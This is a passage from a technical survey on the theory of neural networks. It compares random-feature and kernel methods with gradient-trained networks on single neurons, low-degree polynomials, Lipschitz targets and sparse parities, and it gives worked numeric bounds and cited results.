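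The unit remains hard to approximate with a shorter weight vector if the allowed error is also smaller. Yehudai and Shamir remark on this tradeoff between the length of w\* and the error, and the scaling identity gives its exact form. A unit with weights of length 1 is hard to approximate to within a square error of 1/(50d⁶), and the relative error is the same at every length. The constants in the remark are stricter and correspond to a relative error of 1/(1250d⁶). Kamath and colleagues' version has the same d⁶ factor because they also build the wave from about 6d² ReLUs and divide the error among them.

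These figures assume a moderate bias, but the theorem does not specify which bias makes the unit hard to approximate. It allows biases up to 6d standard deviations of ⟨w\*, x⟩, which is 600 at d = 100, but most of this range can be ruled out. A unit with a very large positive bias is on for practically every input, so its output is linear in x and d + 1 extra features can fit it. A unit with a very large negative bias is practically always off, so the zero function fits it. At d = 100, these fits reach an error of 1/50 once the ReLU's kink is more than about 7.1 standard deviations from the center, so the hard unit's kink must be closer than that. If its bias were negative and its kink were near that limit, the relative error could be much larger than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, but the unit would be active on only about one input in a trillion.

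The paper's abstract states that random features "cannot be used to learn even a single ReLU neuron" unless the network or its weights are exponentially large. That summary is too broad because it omits the required accuracy. The theorem does not rule out reaching 1% relative error with a modest number of random features, and bounds by Hsu and colleagues for smooth targets indicate that a polynomial number is enough for any fixed relative accuracy. At d = 1,000, the theorem requires a match to about two parts in ten billion, whereas an error of one part in ten million would make no difference in most applications. Single-precision arithmetic, which rounds at about six parts in a hundred million, could not reliably achieve the required match even with the correct unit.

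### Learning the neuron by gradient descent

To complete the separation, a training method has to find the neuron to this accuracy. *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods* (Yehudai and Shamir, 2020) studies the case without a bias. The target is σ(⟨v, x⟩) with v of length 1, the trained unit is σ(⟨w, x⟩), and the loss is half the squared error.

When an input turns both units on, both are linear, and a gradient step moves w towards v much as in the linear example. Inputs that turn on only one unit do not undo this progress. The guarantee needs enough inputs that turn on both, so the paper assumes that, in the plane through w and v, the input density is at least β everywhere within a distance α of the origin. The paper shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary by constructing a distribution inside the unit ball on which gradient methods fail with probability at least 1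 − exp(−d/4) over the random start.

For rotationally symmetric inputs, such as Gaussian ones, the angle between w and v never grows. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the squared distance ‖w − v‖² shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λt), with probability exponentially close to 1 over a standard random start. For less symmetric inputs of bounded length, the paper proves a similar geometric rate for gradient descent if w starts within distance 1 of v, which happens about half the time with a suitable random start.

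This is fast enough to reach the accuracy in the lower bound. For Gaussian inputs the square error is at most ‖w − v‖², so at d = 100 the squared distance has to fall from about 2 to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which takes time of about 32/λ. The rate λ does not depend on d, and the best choice of α and β makes it about 3 × 10⁻⁵. As d grows, the required time grows only like 6 ln(d)/λ. The paper's guarantee for stochastic gradient descent, which uses one fresh example per step, is much weaker. Its number of steps grows with the inverse square of the target accuracy, so it is at least of order d¹² here, though still polynomial in d.

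But the hard neuron in the lower bound may have a bias, and *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that a bias makes training considerably harder, although Yehudai and Shamir had expected it to make little difference. If the bias is sufficiently negative, the unit outputs zero on every input, so its gradient is zero and training stops. This happens throughout a whole region of weights, whereas without a bias the only bad stationary point is the origin.

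Gradient descent can start in that region or drift into it. If the inputs fill a small ball and the initial bias is as random as the other weights, there is a probability of nearly one half that training never changes the weights. Starting the bias at zero prevents this, but training can still fail when the target is active on only a small fraction of the inputs. With probability nearly one half, the trained unit then shares no active inputs with the target, so training provides no information about the target's direction.

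Vardi and colleagues' positive result rests on a simple observation. Everywhere in the flat region the loss equals that of the zero function. If training starts with a slightly lower loss and each step lowers it further, it can never enter the region. A small random weight vector with zero bias gives such a start with a probability exponentially close to 1, under these conditions:

- the inputs have bounded length, and their projection onto any direction is not too concentrated in a short interval;
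- the inputs satisfy the same spread condition as before, with constants α and β;
- the target's bias, divided by the length of its weight vector, is no lower than about −0.096α.

From there, each step of size η multiplies the squared distance to the target by at most 1 − γη, where γ depends on the input distribution and the starting point. The paper argues that the bound on input length can be relaxed to cover Gaussian inputs. A second theorem gives a rate that does not depend on the starting point, but it requires rotationally symmetric inputs, a non-negative target bias and a start within distance 1 of the target. *Agnostic Learning of General ReLU Activation Using Gradient Descent* (2022) extended the analysis of units with a bias to labels that no ReLU unit fits exactly.

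Vardi and colleagues consider the separation complete with this result. It does separate polynomial from exponential, but the polynomial is large. For Gaussian inputs cut off at a multiple of √d and a moderate or positive bias, their formulas give on the order of d²² steps, times a logarithm of the accuracy. The hard neuron in the lower bound may have its kink several standard deviations out on the negative side. Covering such a neuron requires a large α, which makes β tiny and raises the exponent of d into the thousands. Gradient descent on a neuron with a moderate bias surely does much better than these worst-case formulas, but the proof of the separation relies on them.

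### Neurons without a bias

The lower bound relies on the neuron having a non-zero bias, as Vardi and colleagues also observe, because the wave consists of shifted ReLUs. Wu and Long (2021), in *A spectral-based analysis of the separation between two-layer neural networks...*, proved an exponential lower bound for a neuron without a bias, σ(⟨v, x⟩), where v has length 1 and the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere. The bias is therefore needed for the earlier proof but not for an exponential gap.

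This proof starts from the kernel k(x, x′), defined as the average of σ(⟨v, x⟩)σ(⟨v, x′⟩) over all directions v, rather than from nearly uncorrelated functions. The N fixed features that fit an average neuron best are the kernel's N leading eigenfunctions, just as the leading principal components give the best low-dimensional summary of a data set. The remaining error equals the sum of all the other eigenvalues, so showing that the eigenvalues decline slowly is enough to prove that many features are needed.

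For ReLU units, the average square error with N random features is at least C(d) · N^(−3/(d−1)), where C(d) shrinks only polynomially as d grows. The bound holds however large the readout coefficients are. If the random features are rotationally symmetric, it also holds for every v, in expectation over the draw of the features. At d = 100, halving the bound takes 2³³ (about 8.6 billion) times as many features.

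The paper gives C(d) explicitly only for step units, which output 1 when ⟨v, x⟩ is positive and 0 otherwise. For these, C(d) = 1/d and the exponent is −1/(d − 1). At d = 100, the expected relative error is at least 1.7% with a million random features and at least 1% with 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. These errors are large enough to matter in practice, unlike the 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the earlier theorem. But a step is harder to approximate than a ReLU, and the lower bound on relative error with 2ᵈ features is about 1/d, which shrinks as the dimension grows.

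Wu and Long write that they remove all the restrictions of the 2019 theorem. They do remove the unspecified bias and the limit on the coefficients, although Kamath and colleagues had already dealt with the coefficient limit. But their result is weaker for individual draws. For up to 2ᵈ features, they guarantee only a polynomially small probability that the error is at least polynomially small in d, so they do not establish that a typical draw fails.

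The result also depends on the activation having a kink or jump. For smooth activations such as the sigmoid, Wu and Long show that N well-chosen fixed features can approximate every neuron with weights of length 1 to a squared error of order d/N. The exponential gap returns only when the length of the weights grows as a power of d.

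## How degree and smoothness set the number of random features needed

The targets that random features have so far failed to approximate efficiently oscillate quickly, have a kink or jump, or must be approximated very accurately. Many targets have none of these properties, and the number of random features they need is only polynomial in d. When the inputs are uniform on a sphere, this number depends on the degree of the polynomial needed to approximate the target well enough.

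### One degree at a time

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) studies inputs that are uniform on the sphere of radius √d, which behave much like standard Gaussian inputs in high dimensions. The hidden weight vectors are uniform on the unit sphere, and the units have no random biases.

For any whole number ℓ, the target is the sum of a low part, which is the polynomial of degree at most ℓ closest to it in square error, and a high part, which is the remainder. Suppose d grows while N stays between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), separated from each end by at least a factor of a small power of d. Then, with probability tending to 1, the best readout fits the low part almost perfectly and captures almost nothing of the high part. Its square error equals the mean square of the high part, up to a vanishing fraction of the target's mean square. For example,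 when N is between d and d², random features do no better than a linear function of the inputs. The error falls in steps when plotted against log N / log d, with a drop at each whole number.

The negative half of the theorem holds for almost any activation. The positive half needs an activation that contains every degree up to ℓ. The plain ReLU has no odd degree above 1, because it equals u/2 + |u|/2, a linear function plus an even one. Without biases, no number of ReLU units can fit a cubic harmonic. Moving the kink away from zero by almost any amount restores the missing degrees.

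When N is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), tangent features fit the part of the target of degree at most ℓ + 1 and nothing above it. This is one degree higher than random features reach, because each hidden unit supplies d tangent features. The theorem leaves out the derivatives with respect to the readout, which would add only one more feature per unit. With the same number of trained parameters, the tangent and random-feature models fit the same degree, but the tangent model takes less compute to run because it gets d features from each random projection.

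### Why the theorem holds for each target

The natural building blocks on a sphere are the spherical harmonics. A harmonic of degree k is a polynomial of degree k, restricted to the sphere, that has an inner product of zero with every polynomial of lower degree. The number of linearly independent ones is

B(d, k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) × C(k + d − 3, k − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. For fixed k this grows like dᵏ/k!.

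N features capture an average share of at most N/B(d, k) over an orthonormal basis of degree-k harmonics, because the space of these harmonics has dimension B(d, k). The rotation argument for single-index targets extends this bound to the expected share of each harmonic. Rotating a harmonic doesn't change its expected share, and its rotated copies spread evenly across the space, so its expected share equals the average over the space.

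Different degrees do not interfere in this average, and B(d, k) never falls as k rises. For any target fixed before the draw, it follows that

expected square error ≥ (1 − N/B(d, ℓ+1)) × (mean square of the high part).

This holds at every N and every d ≥ 3, even if the model also includes all polynomials of degree at most ℓ without counting them toward N. The same argument covers tangent features, with Nd in place of N, and the target need not be a single-index function.

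Ghorbani and colleagues prove their lower bound by a different route. Let V be the vector whose entry Vᵢ is the inner product of the high part with feature i, and let U be the N × N matrix of inner products between features. The best readout captures VᵀU⁻¹V of the high part's mean square. A random feature spreads its degree-k component over all the degree-k harmonics, so the Vᵢ are small on average, whatever the target. The high-degree components of two features with random directions are also nearly uncorrelated, which keeps the eigenvalues of U well above zero, so enormous coefficients do not help. These two facts limit the captured share to a small multiple of N/B(d, ℓ+1).

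The positive half holds for a similar reason. Once N is much larger than d^ℓ, there are far more features than linearly independent polynomials of degree at most ℓ, so a readout can produce any such polynomial in many ways. If it spreads the coefficients over many features, the features' high-degree components largely cancel.

### Simulations with a quadratic and a cubic

Ghorbani and colleagues tested the models on two targets. The quadratic one adds the squares of the first half of the coordinates and subtracts the squares of the second half. The cubic one is the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates. They used ReLU units with the kink at 0.5, fitted the models by least squares, and measured the error on 1,500 new inputs.

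Random features did not beat a constant predictor on the quadratic target at d = 20, 30, 50 and 100. Tangent features beat it on the quadratic target at d = 30 and 50, and their error appeared to approach zero as the number of training examples grew. They did not beat the constant predictor on the cubic target at those two dimensions.

The next experiment fitted the cubic with a network whose hidden weight vectors had random lengths and each pointed along a randomly chosen coordinate axis. Only the readout was fitted to data, yet the error was well below that of a constant predictor. The first models therefore failed because their directions were drawn without regard to the target, not because their weights were frozen. This network's directions were restricted to the axes because the cubic is a sum of one-variable functions. The result shows that a good small network exists, but not that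 training would find it.

*Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, by Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, compares random-feature models with fully trained networks on quadratic targets. The inputs are Gaussian, the target is ⟨x, Bx⟩ plus a constant for some symmetric matrix B, and the number of neurons N is proportional to the input dimension d. If the random weights are rotationally symmetric, the relative error of random features is at least 1 − (tr B)²/(d‖B‖²) in the limit, where tr B is the sum of B's diagonal entries and ‖B‖² is the sum of all its squared entries. The only quadratic function these features capture is the squared length of x.

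For the target x₁² − 1 with d = 450 and N = 225, the formulas give a relative error of at least 99.8% for random features and about 25% for tangent features of units with a quadratic activation. Full training of such units brings the error to zero. Simulations at d = 450 agreed closely with the formulas. The paper proves that stochastic gradient descent, in the limit of small steps and long training, fits the N most important eigendirections of B when B has no negative eigenvalues. For this target, only one eigendirection has a nonzero eigenvalue. Tangent features fit N random directions instead, so for quadratics they match full training once N reaches d. The paper suggests that the gap persists at larger N for higher degrees.

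### What "exponential" means for polynomials

As with the parities, the number of random features needed grows polynomially with d at a fixed degree and exponentially with the degree. The table gives the lower bound above for harmonics at d = 100.

| Degree | Independent harmonics | Random features needed for 10% relative error (at least) | Width needed with tangent features (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
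| 2 | 5,049 | 4,545 | 46 |
| 3 | 171,600 | 154,440 | 1,545 |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 3,974,603 | 39,747 |

Going from degree 2 to degree 3 multiplies the number of random features needed by 34, and going to degree 4 multiplies it by another 26. At d = 1,000, degree 4 requires about 38 billion random features. That is too many to be practical, but the number does not grow exponentially in d.

The table also shows why the staircase is less sharp at realistic sizes. The drop for degree k comes near dᵏ/k! features rather than dᵏ, so at d = 100 the quadratic and cubic drops are only a factor of 34 apart. With 50,000 features, the bound allows a model to capture up to 29% of a cubic harmonic.

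A single ReLU unit without a bias is not a polynomial, but low-degree polynomials approximate it well. For large d, the best linear fit leaves a relative error of 18%, the best quadratic 2.3% and the best polynomial of degree 4 about 0.9%. The number of random features needed to reach 1% error therefore grows polynomially with d. At d = 100, the lower bound is still more than two million random features, while one trained unit is enough. Polynomials of degree up to d cannot reach the accuracy in Yehudai and Shamir's theorem, a relative error of order 1/d⁶, and above degree d the number of harmonics is exponential in d.

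A wide network can learn low-degree polynomials without changing its hidden weights. Suppose a target equals the average of a(w)σ(⟨w, x⟩) over the random draw of w, for some coefficient function a. The target's squared kernel norm is the smallest possible average of a(w)² over all such functions a. *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026) gives the standard consequence that on the order of (kernel norm)²/ε² random features are enough for an expected root-mean-square error of ε. For a degree-k harmonic with a mean square of 1, the squared norm is roughly dᵏ divided by the square of the activation's degree-k coefficient, so on the order of dᵏ/ε² features are enough for a fixed degree and activation.

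Earlier proofs had a looser dependence on the degree. In one by Vempala and Wilmes, cited by Ghorbani and colleagues, the number of random features and the number of examples are both d raised to a constant multiple of the degree. Yehudai and Shamir also prove a positive result for polynomials, but they require accuracy at every point of the unit ball rather than on average. Hsu and colleagues note that the width in this result then grows exponentially with the square of the degree.

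### The number of training examples

All of this assumes the best possible readout, as if the data were unlimited. With m examples and unlimited features, the same staircase appears with m in place of N. A kernel method has one feature K(x, xⱼ) for each training input xⱼ. If the kernel depends only on ⟨x, xⱼ⟩, this is a random-feature model whose random weight vectors are the training inputs, so the lower bound also applies.

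With fewer than about d^(ℓ+1) examples, therefore, no kernel method of this kind can beat the best polynomial of degree ℓ. Ghorbani and colleagues note that these methods include lazy training of fully connected networks of any depth, given the usual Gaussian initialization. Kernel ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on the squared kernel norm, matches the best such polynomial once the number of examples m is well above d^ℓ log d. This holds even when the penalty is so small that the model fits its training data, including the noise, almost exactly. Gradient descent on a single unit, however, needs only on the order of d log d examples to learn a target of the same form, under technical conditions on the activation.

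When the number of features N and the number of samples m are both finite, the smaller one limits how accurate the model can be. Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured this, and Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) proved it in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*. If N exceeds m by a factor of a small power of m, random features do as well as the full kernel method, and adding more makes no appreciable difference. If N is smaller than m by a similar factor, the number of features limits accuracy. The proof also covers uniform ±1 inputs, where the parities of k coordinates replace the degree-k harmonics.

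These theorems leave out the cases where N or m is near a whole power of d, or where N and m are of similar size. Hu, Lu and Misiakiewicz (2024) cover these cases in *Asymptotics of Random Feature Regression Beyond the Linear Scaling Regime*. Outside special peaks, the test error is roughly the larger of two errors: the error with m examples and unlimited features, and the error with N features and unlimited examples. Near N = m, the error has a peak that grows without limit as the penalty shrinks, because the features can only just fit the training data and the fit becomes unstable. Smaller peaks can appear near m = d^ℓ/ℓ!. Their results hold for typical targets, whose high-degree coefficients are random, and they conjecture the same for every target.

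Some results seem to contradict the rule that N should exceed m. *Random feature approximation for general spectral methods* (2025) proves that about √m log m random features preserve the optimal learning rate for a broad family of kernel algorithms, including gradient descent and its accelerated versions. Earlier theorems this precise covered only ridge regression. With m = 5,000 examples, √m is about 71.

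The √m results keep d fixed, assume a target with finite kernel norm, and describe how fast the error shrinks as m grows, ignoring constant factors. In the staircase theorems, d grows along with m, and the error often does not shrink to zero. The squared kernel norm of a degree-k harmonic is of order dᵏ, so a rate that leaves out this factor is of little use until m is far larger than dᵏ. The experiments in the 2025 paper used inputs with 1 and 14 dimensions, where this matters much less than at d = 100. For intermediate cases, *Random features and polynomial rules* (2024) cites newer work that bounds the test error at any input dimension, using only the eigenvalues of the feature map.

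### Smooth functions

Most targets have no specified degree, but many have a limit on how steeply they change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance t never changes the output by more than Lt. This limits its high-degree content because, on the sphere of radius √d, a degree-k harmonic with a mean square of 1 has an average squared slope of k(k + d − 2)/d, which is about k when k is much smaller than d. The part of an L-Lipschitz target above degree ℓ therefore has a mean square of at most L²/(ℓ + 1). A degree of about L²/ε² is enough to reach a root-mean-square error of ε, and the staircase theorem then suggests on the order of d^(L²/ε²) random features.

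Hsu and colleagues prove bounds of this form for inputs uniform on the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ. Up to constant factors, the logarithm of the number of random ReLU units needed is the smaller of

(L²/ε²) · log(2 + dε²/L²) and d · log(2 + L²/(dε²)).

With a suitable rule for drawing the weights, this many units are enough for every L-Lipschitz target whose mean is at most L in absolute value. The rule may depend on L/ε but not on the target. Conversely, for every rule that treats the coordinates alike, some L-Lipschitz target needs this many units for a 50% chance of success.

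If L/ε stays constant as d grows, the first expression is smaller and the number of units is polynomial in d. The exponent is proportional to (L/ε)², so halving the allowed error quadruples it. If L/ε grows like √d, both expressions are proportional to d and the number of units is exponential in d. A Lipschitz constant of this size is not unusual, since a function with a fixed slope in each of its d coordinates has L proportional to √d.

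The hard target from earlier, a sine of a sum of coordinates, shows both cases. With d = 100 and a required relative error of 1/16, L/ε is about 31 for sin(π(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)), and an even chance of success takes at least 40,425 random units. For a sum of 50 coordinates, L/ε is about 126 and the requirement rises to 2.5 × 10²⁸ units. The two functions have the same slope along each coordinate they include and differ only in how many they include.

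Both halves of the proof use sinusoids. The upper bound starts by writing the target as a sum of waves sin(π⟨K, x⟩) and cos(π⟨K, x⟩), where K is a vector of whole numbers. If the target is periodic on the cube, the squared coefficients, each multiplied by π²‖K‖², sum to at most L². The waves with ‖K‖ above r therefore have a combined mean square of at most L²/(π²r²) and can be dropped once r is a suitable multiple of L/ε. (Reflecting the target handles the non-periodic case.) Each remaining wave varies along a single direction, so a continuous mixture of ReLU units can reproduce it. A large enough random sample of units then approximates the mixture.

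The lower bound uses the same waves as targets. They are orthonormal after scaling, so by the counting argument, the number of features must be at least proportional to the number of waves. The number of waves equals the number of whole-number vectors K with length at most r. When r is constant, each vector has at most r² nonzero entries, so there are on the order of d^(r²) vectors. When r grows like √d, a constant fraction of the entries can be nonzero, and the number of vectors is exponential in d.

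The lower and upper bounds grow in the same way but differ greatly in size. The lower bound uses the number of waves up to r = L/(18ε), while the upper bound uses the square of the number up to 2L/ε. At d = 100 and L/ε = 18, the lower bound is about 50 units and the upper bound's formula gives more than 10²⁴⁰, so the theorem is of little use for choosing a width.

If L/ε is constant, a polynomial number of random features is enough for every L-Lipschitz target on this cube, so no trained network of any depth can have an exponential advantage in width there. Safran and colleagues had asked whether some 1-Lipschitz function that a three-layer network of polynomial width can represent requires exponential width with two layers. Hsu and colleagues use the polynomial bound to show that, for square error at constant accuracy on this cube, no such function exists.

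A polynomial advantage can still be very large, because d in these bounds is the number of directions in which the weights are drawn, even if the target uses only a few of them. On the sphere in 100 dimensions, polynomials of degree at most 3 form a space of about 177,000 dimensions, but those that depend only on five known directions form a space of 56 dimensions. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore suggest drawing the random weights within the relevant directions when these are known; otherwise, training has to find them.

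## How gradient descent finds the features that random draws miss

A random draw fixes the hidden weights without using labels, whereas gradient descent uses labels at every step. Even the first step can move the hidden weights towards the directions or coordinates that the labels depend on. The part of the first gradient that points towards them is often small, and its size largely determines how many examples training needs.

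### The first gradient on a hidden unit

Consider a two-layer network whose output is close to zero at the start, as happens when the initial readout coefficients are small. Let y be the label and let the loss be half the squared error. For a unit with hidden weights w, bias b and readout coefficient a, gradient descent moves w in the direction

a · E[ y σ′(⟨w, x⟩ + b) x ].

For a ReLU, σ′ is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. Each entry of this vector is therefore the correlation between the label and one input coordinate, counting only the inputs that turn the unit on. Once the output is no longer close to zero, the gradient gains a second term. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024) point out in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* that computing this term requires no labels, so all the information about the target comes from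 the correlation.

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and the target is a single-index function g(⟨v, x⟩), where v and w have length 1. The label depends only on ⟨v, x⟩, and whether the unit is on depends only on ⟨w, x⟩. The gradient's components perpendicular to both v and w therefore average to zero, so the expected step lies in the plane of v and w. It can only change the length of w and turn w towards or away from v.

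The strength of this turn depends on the shape of g. The Hermite polynomials 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2, (z³ − 3z)/√6 and so on are orthonormal when z is a standard normal variable. Let gⱼ and σⱼ be the coefficients of g and of the activation on the polynomial of degree j, and let ρ = ⟨v, w⟩ be the overlap between the unit and the target direction. Components of different degrees are uncorrelated, and two components of the same degree j have a correlation of ρʲ. The average of the label times the unit's output is therefore Σⱼ gⱼσⱼρʲ, and its slope in ρ is

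Σⱼ j gⱼσⱼ ρʲ⁻¹.

A random unit vector has an overlap ρ of about 1/√d with v, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000. The push from a linear component does not depend on ρ, but at this overlap the push from a quadratic component is multiplied by 0.01 and the push from a cubic component by 0.0001. The quadratic and cubic pushes grow with ρ, so learning speeds up once it is under way.

### The information exponent

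The information exponent s of a single-index target is the lowest degree j ≥ 1 at which gⱼ is not zero. It is 1 for a ReLU, 2 for z² and 3 for z³ − 3z. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath introduced the name in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (2020), where they defined it as the degree of the first non-zero term when the expected loss is expanded in powers of ρ.

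A rough calculation gives the number of examples needed for each s. One-pass gradient descent uses each example for only one step. With step size η, a step raises ρ by about ηρ^(s−1), ignoring constants. The gradient from a single example also has a random part of length about √d, so rescaling w to length 1 after the step shrinks ρ by about η²dρ/2. The overlap therefore grows only if η is below roughly ρ^(s−2)/d. For s ≥ 3 and a starting overlap of 1/√d, this limit is d^(−s/2). At that step size, reaching a sizeable overlap takes about ρ^(2−s)/η = d^(s−1) steps, and therefore d^(s−1) examples. The same reasoning gives d log d examples for s = 2 and d for s = 1.

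Ben Arous and colleagues proved these rates up to extra logarithmic factors, along with nearly matching lower bounds for one-pass training over a wide range of step sizes. When s is at least 2, training uses almost all the examples to reach a non-trivial overlap with v, and then needs only about d more to get close to v.

The number of examples needed by random features and the kernel methods of the previous section depends on the highest degree q in a polynomial target, while the number needed by one-pass gradient descent depends on the lowest degree s. If the target has a linear and a fifth-degree component, the kernel methods need on the order of d⁵ examples and gradient descent needs on the order of d. If the target has only a degree-k component, s and q are both k, and gradient descent needs only a factor of d fewer examples.

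The saving in width is much larger. At d = 100, as computed earlier, a cubic target on the sphere needs at least 154,440 random features for 10% relative error. *Learning Single-Index Models with Shallow Neural Networks* (Bietti, Bruna and colleagues, 2022) studies a network whose sufficient width depends on the smoothness of g but not on d. All its units share one trained direction and differ only in their random signs and biases, which stay frozen. Once training has brought the shared direction to v, the readout only has to fit a function of one variable instead of d, and random biases are good enough for that. Gradient flow learns the target from about dˢ examples when s is at least 3.

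### Using the same examples again

One-pass training uses the label only through its correlation with functions of x. Algorithms limited to noisy correlations need on the order of d^(s/2) examples, unless they make exponentially many queries. Lee and colleagues showed that gradient descent on the squared error can learn from fewer examples if it uses each batch for two consecutive steps, which disproved some researchers' conjecture that it could not.

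The effect is easiest to follow for one example (x, y) and a unit that starts at w = 0, with a readout coefficient of 1. The first step sets w = ησ′(0)yx. When the second step uses the same example, ⟨w, x⟩ equals ησ′(0)‖x‖²y, so the step adds

η y σ′(ησ′(0)‖x‖² y) x.

Since ‖x‖² is about d, a step size of order 1/d keeps the argument of σ′ comparable in size to y. The second step therefore correlates x with a nonlinear function of the label, which can include y² and y³, even though the loss function is unchanged. If the second step used a fresh example, the two labels would be independent and these powers would not appear.

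For the cubic target y = z³ − 3z, with z = ⟨v, x⟩, the average of yz is zero, so a single gradient step gets no linear signal. But the average of y³z is 324, so training on y³ would behave like training on a target with information exponent 1. The repeated step contains a y³ term.

The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the label can produce. It is at most 2 for every polynomial, and 1 for every polynomial that is not an even function. Lee and colleagues prove that about d examples, times powers of log d, are enough to learn any single-index polynomial, with a network whose width grows only like a power of log d. The polynomial's degree no longer appears in the exponent of d, but the constant factor grows exponentially with the degree. For a non-polynomial target with a generative exponent p of at least 2, they need about d^(p−1) examples.

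Their simulation used a more standard network of 1,024 ReLU units on a cubic target. Repeated gradient descent on one fixed batch reached low test error with a number of examples roughly proportional to d. One-pass training did not even find the direction with on the order of d² examples.

For p above 2, d^(p−1) exceeds the known lower bound of d^(p/2) for algorithms that may use noisy averages of any function of x and y. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) closes this gap, up to logarithms, with a gradient-based method that also perturbs the weights. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) benefits from a transformed label without repeating batches, by training the two layers at different speeds. If the readout's learning rate is large enough, almost d examples suffice when the square of g has an information exponent of 1 or 2, as the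 square of z³ − 3z does.

Targets that are even functions, such as z², are harder because no function of their label has a linear component. One-pass training with step sizes up to order 1/d needs about d log d examples for them, and using each example twice does not remove the log d factor. Kovačević, Ji and colleagues (2026) studied training that uses the entire data set at every step in *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD*. For z² and a loss that falls as the label and the unit's output become more correlated, the log d factor remains because training converges to the leading eigenvector of Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ. The true direction contributes about 3m to this sum, where m is the number of examples, but the example with the largest label contributes about 2d log m along its own direction. A few extreme examples therefore dominate the sum when m is well below d log d.

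Capping the quadratic at a constant, in both the target and the trained unit, removes these extremes. About d examples are then enough for a non-trivial overlap, while one-pass training on the same capped function still needs d log d. This reduction is modest, since log d is 9.2 at d = 10,000. The paper also proves exact recovery after about log d steps for the squared error and a small starting vector.

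These results suggest that lower bounds for gradient descent depend more on the training procedure than those for random features do. A bound for one-pass training may not hold when training reuses examples, but the counting argument for random features applies to every readout, regardless of how it is trained.

### Sparse parities

For a parity, the first gradient has to pick out coordinates instead of a direction. In one example, there are 101 uniform ±1 inputs, the target is x₁x₂, and a ReLU unit has random signs as weights and no bias. The step in w₁ is proportional to the average of x₁x₂ · x₁, which equals x₂, with inputs that leave the unit off counted as zero. This average is about 0.04 in size, because the unit is slightly more likely to be on when x₂ has the same sign as its weight. The step in w₂ is the same size. For any other weight wⱼ, the average is of x₁x₂xⱼ and is only 0.0004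 in size. With 10,000 examples, the sampling noise in each entry is about 0.007, so the two relevant weights stand out.

For a parity of k coordinates, the gradient entries for those coordinates are of order d^(−(k−1)/2), given a suitable bias, and the others are smaller by a factor of about d. Distinguishing the relevant entries from noise therefore takes on the order of d^(k−1) examples. As with a pure degree-k single-index target, training mainly reduces the required width, since k + 1 trained units can compute the parity.

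Ordinary networks learn sparse parities from uniform inputs. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak et al., 2022) reports that, across a variety of architectures, the loss stays flat for a long time and then drops suddenly, after a number of steps that grows as d raised to a power proportional to k. The paper's analysis shows that the gap between relevant and irrelevant gradient entries slowly amplifies the right weights from the beginning, although this progress doesn't show in the loss or accuracy. This rules out the explanation that training searches blindly until it gets lucky.

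Daniely and Malach (2020), in *Learning Parities with Neural Networks*, prove a separation for parities of an odd number k of coordinates, using inputs chosen so that these coordinates correlate strongly with the label. Half of the inputs are uniform. In the other half, the k coordinates all have the same sign, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label equals that sign because k is odd. Over the whole distribution, each of the k coordinates therefore has a correlation of 1/2 with the label, and every other coordinate has none.

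After one gradient step, a useful fraction of the units compute approximately σ(τ(sum of the relevant coordinates) + b) for various τ. The readout can combine these units into the parity, much as in the construction given earlier. Later steps barely move the hidden weights, so the remaining problem is nearly linear.

Fixed features still struggle with the uniform half. The paper uses the hinge loss, which is 1 for a model that outputs zero and 0 for a model that gets every sign right by a sufficient margin. For N fixed features with values between −1 and 1, and a readout vector of length at most B, some parity has a loss of at least

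1/2 − √N · B / (√2 · 2ᵏ).

In a random-feature model, either the number of features or the size of the coefficients must be exponential in k. The learned network needs a width only polynomial in k, but the proof requires d to be at least on the order of k³⁴/ε⁴ for a loss of ε. For k = 7, k³⁴ is about 5 × 10²⁸, so the theorem describes growth rates but gives no guarantee at realistic sizes.

### When the first gradient carries almost no signal

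In Daniely and Malach's example, a linear function of the input already predicts the label better than chance. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* proves that gradient descent needs some advantage of this kind when training starts from a model that outputs zero on every input.

The theorem allows each gradient to contain an error of length up to τ, to model the noise of a finite sample. If gradient descent is certain to beat the zero function whatever these errors are, the first gradient must be longer than τ. Otherwise, an error could cancel it at every step, and the weights would never move. At the start, the network has the same gradient as the linear model over its tangent features. For half the squared error, one well-chosen step along that gradient lowers the linear model's loss by at least τ²/(2C²), where C bounds the size of the network's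 gradients and outputs. The tangent features must therefore beat the zero function by at least this much.

With m examples, τ is of order C/√m and the required advantage is of order 1/m, or about one part in a million for a million examples. An advantage this small would be useless for prediction, but it can be enough to start training.

To show how large the difference can become, the paper mixes uniform inputs with a share r of biased inputs, whose coordinates are independent and average 1/2 each. On the biased inputs, every relevant coordinate has a correlation of 2^(−(k−1)) with a k-bit parity, four times that of an irrelevant one. The paper constructs a network that separates the relevant coordinates from the irrelevant ones in one gradient step and then outputs the exact parity. With k = log₂ d, no kernel with a polynomial number of features can guarantee an advantage much greater than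 r/2 over the zero function, and r can shrink like any power of 1/d.

The construction has many fixed weights, so the paper also tested an ordinary network of 128 ReLU units on a seven-bit parity with d = 128. The network learned the parity when r was at least 0.05. At r = 0.05, predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5, and a fixed set of features, equal in number to the network's tangent features, cannot guarantee a loss much below 0.475.

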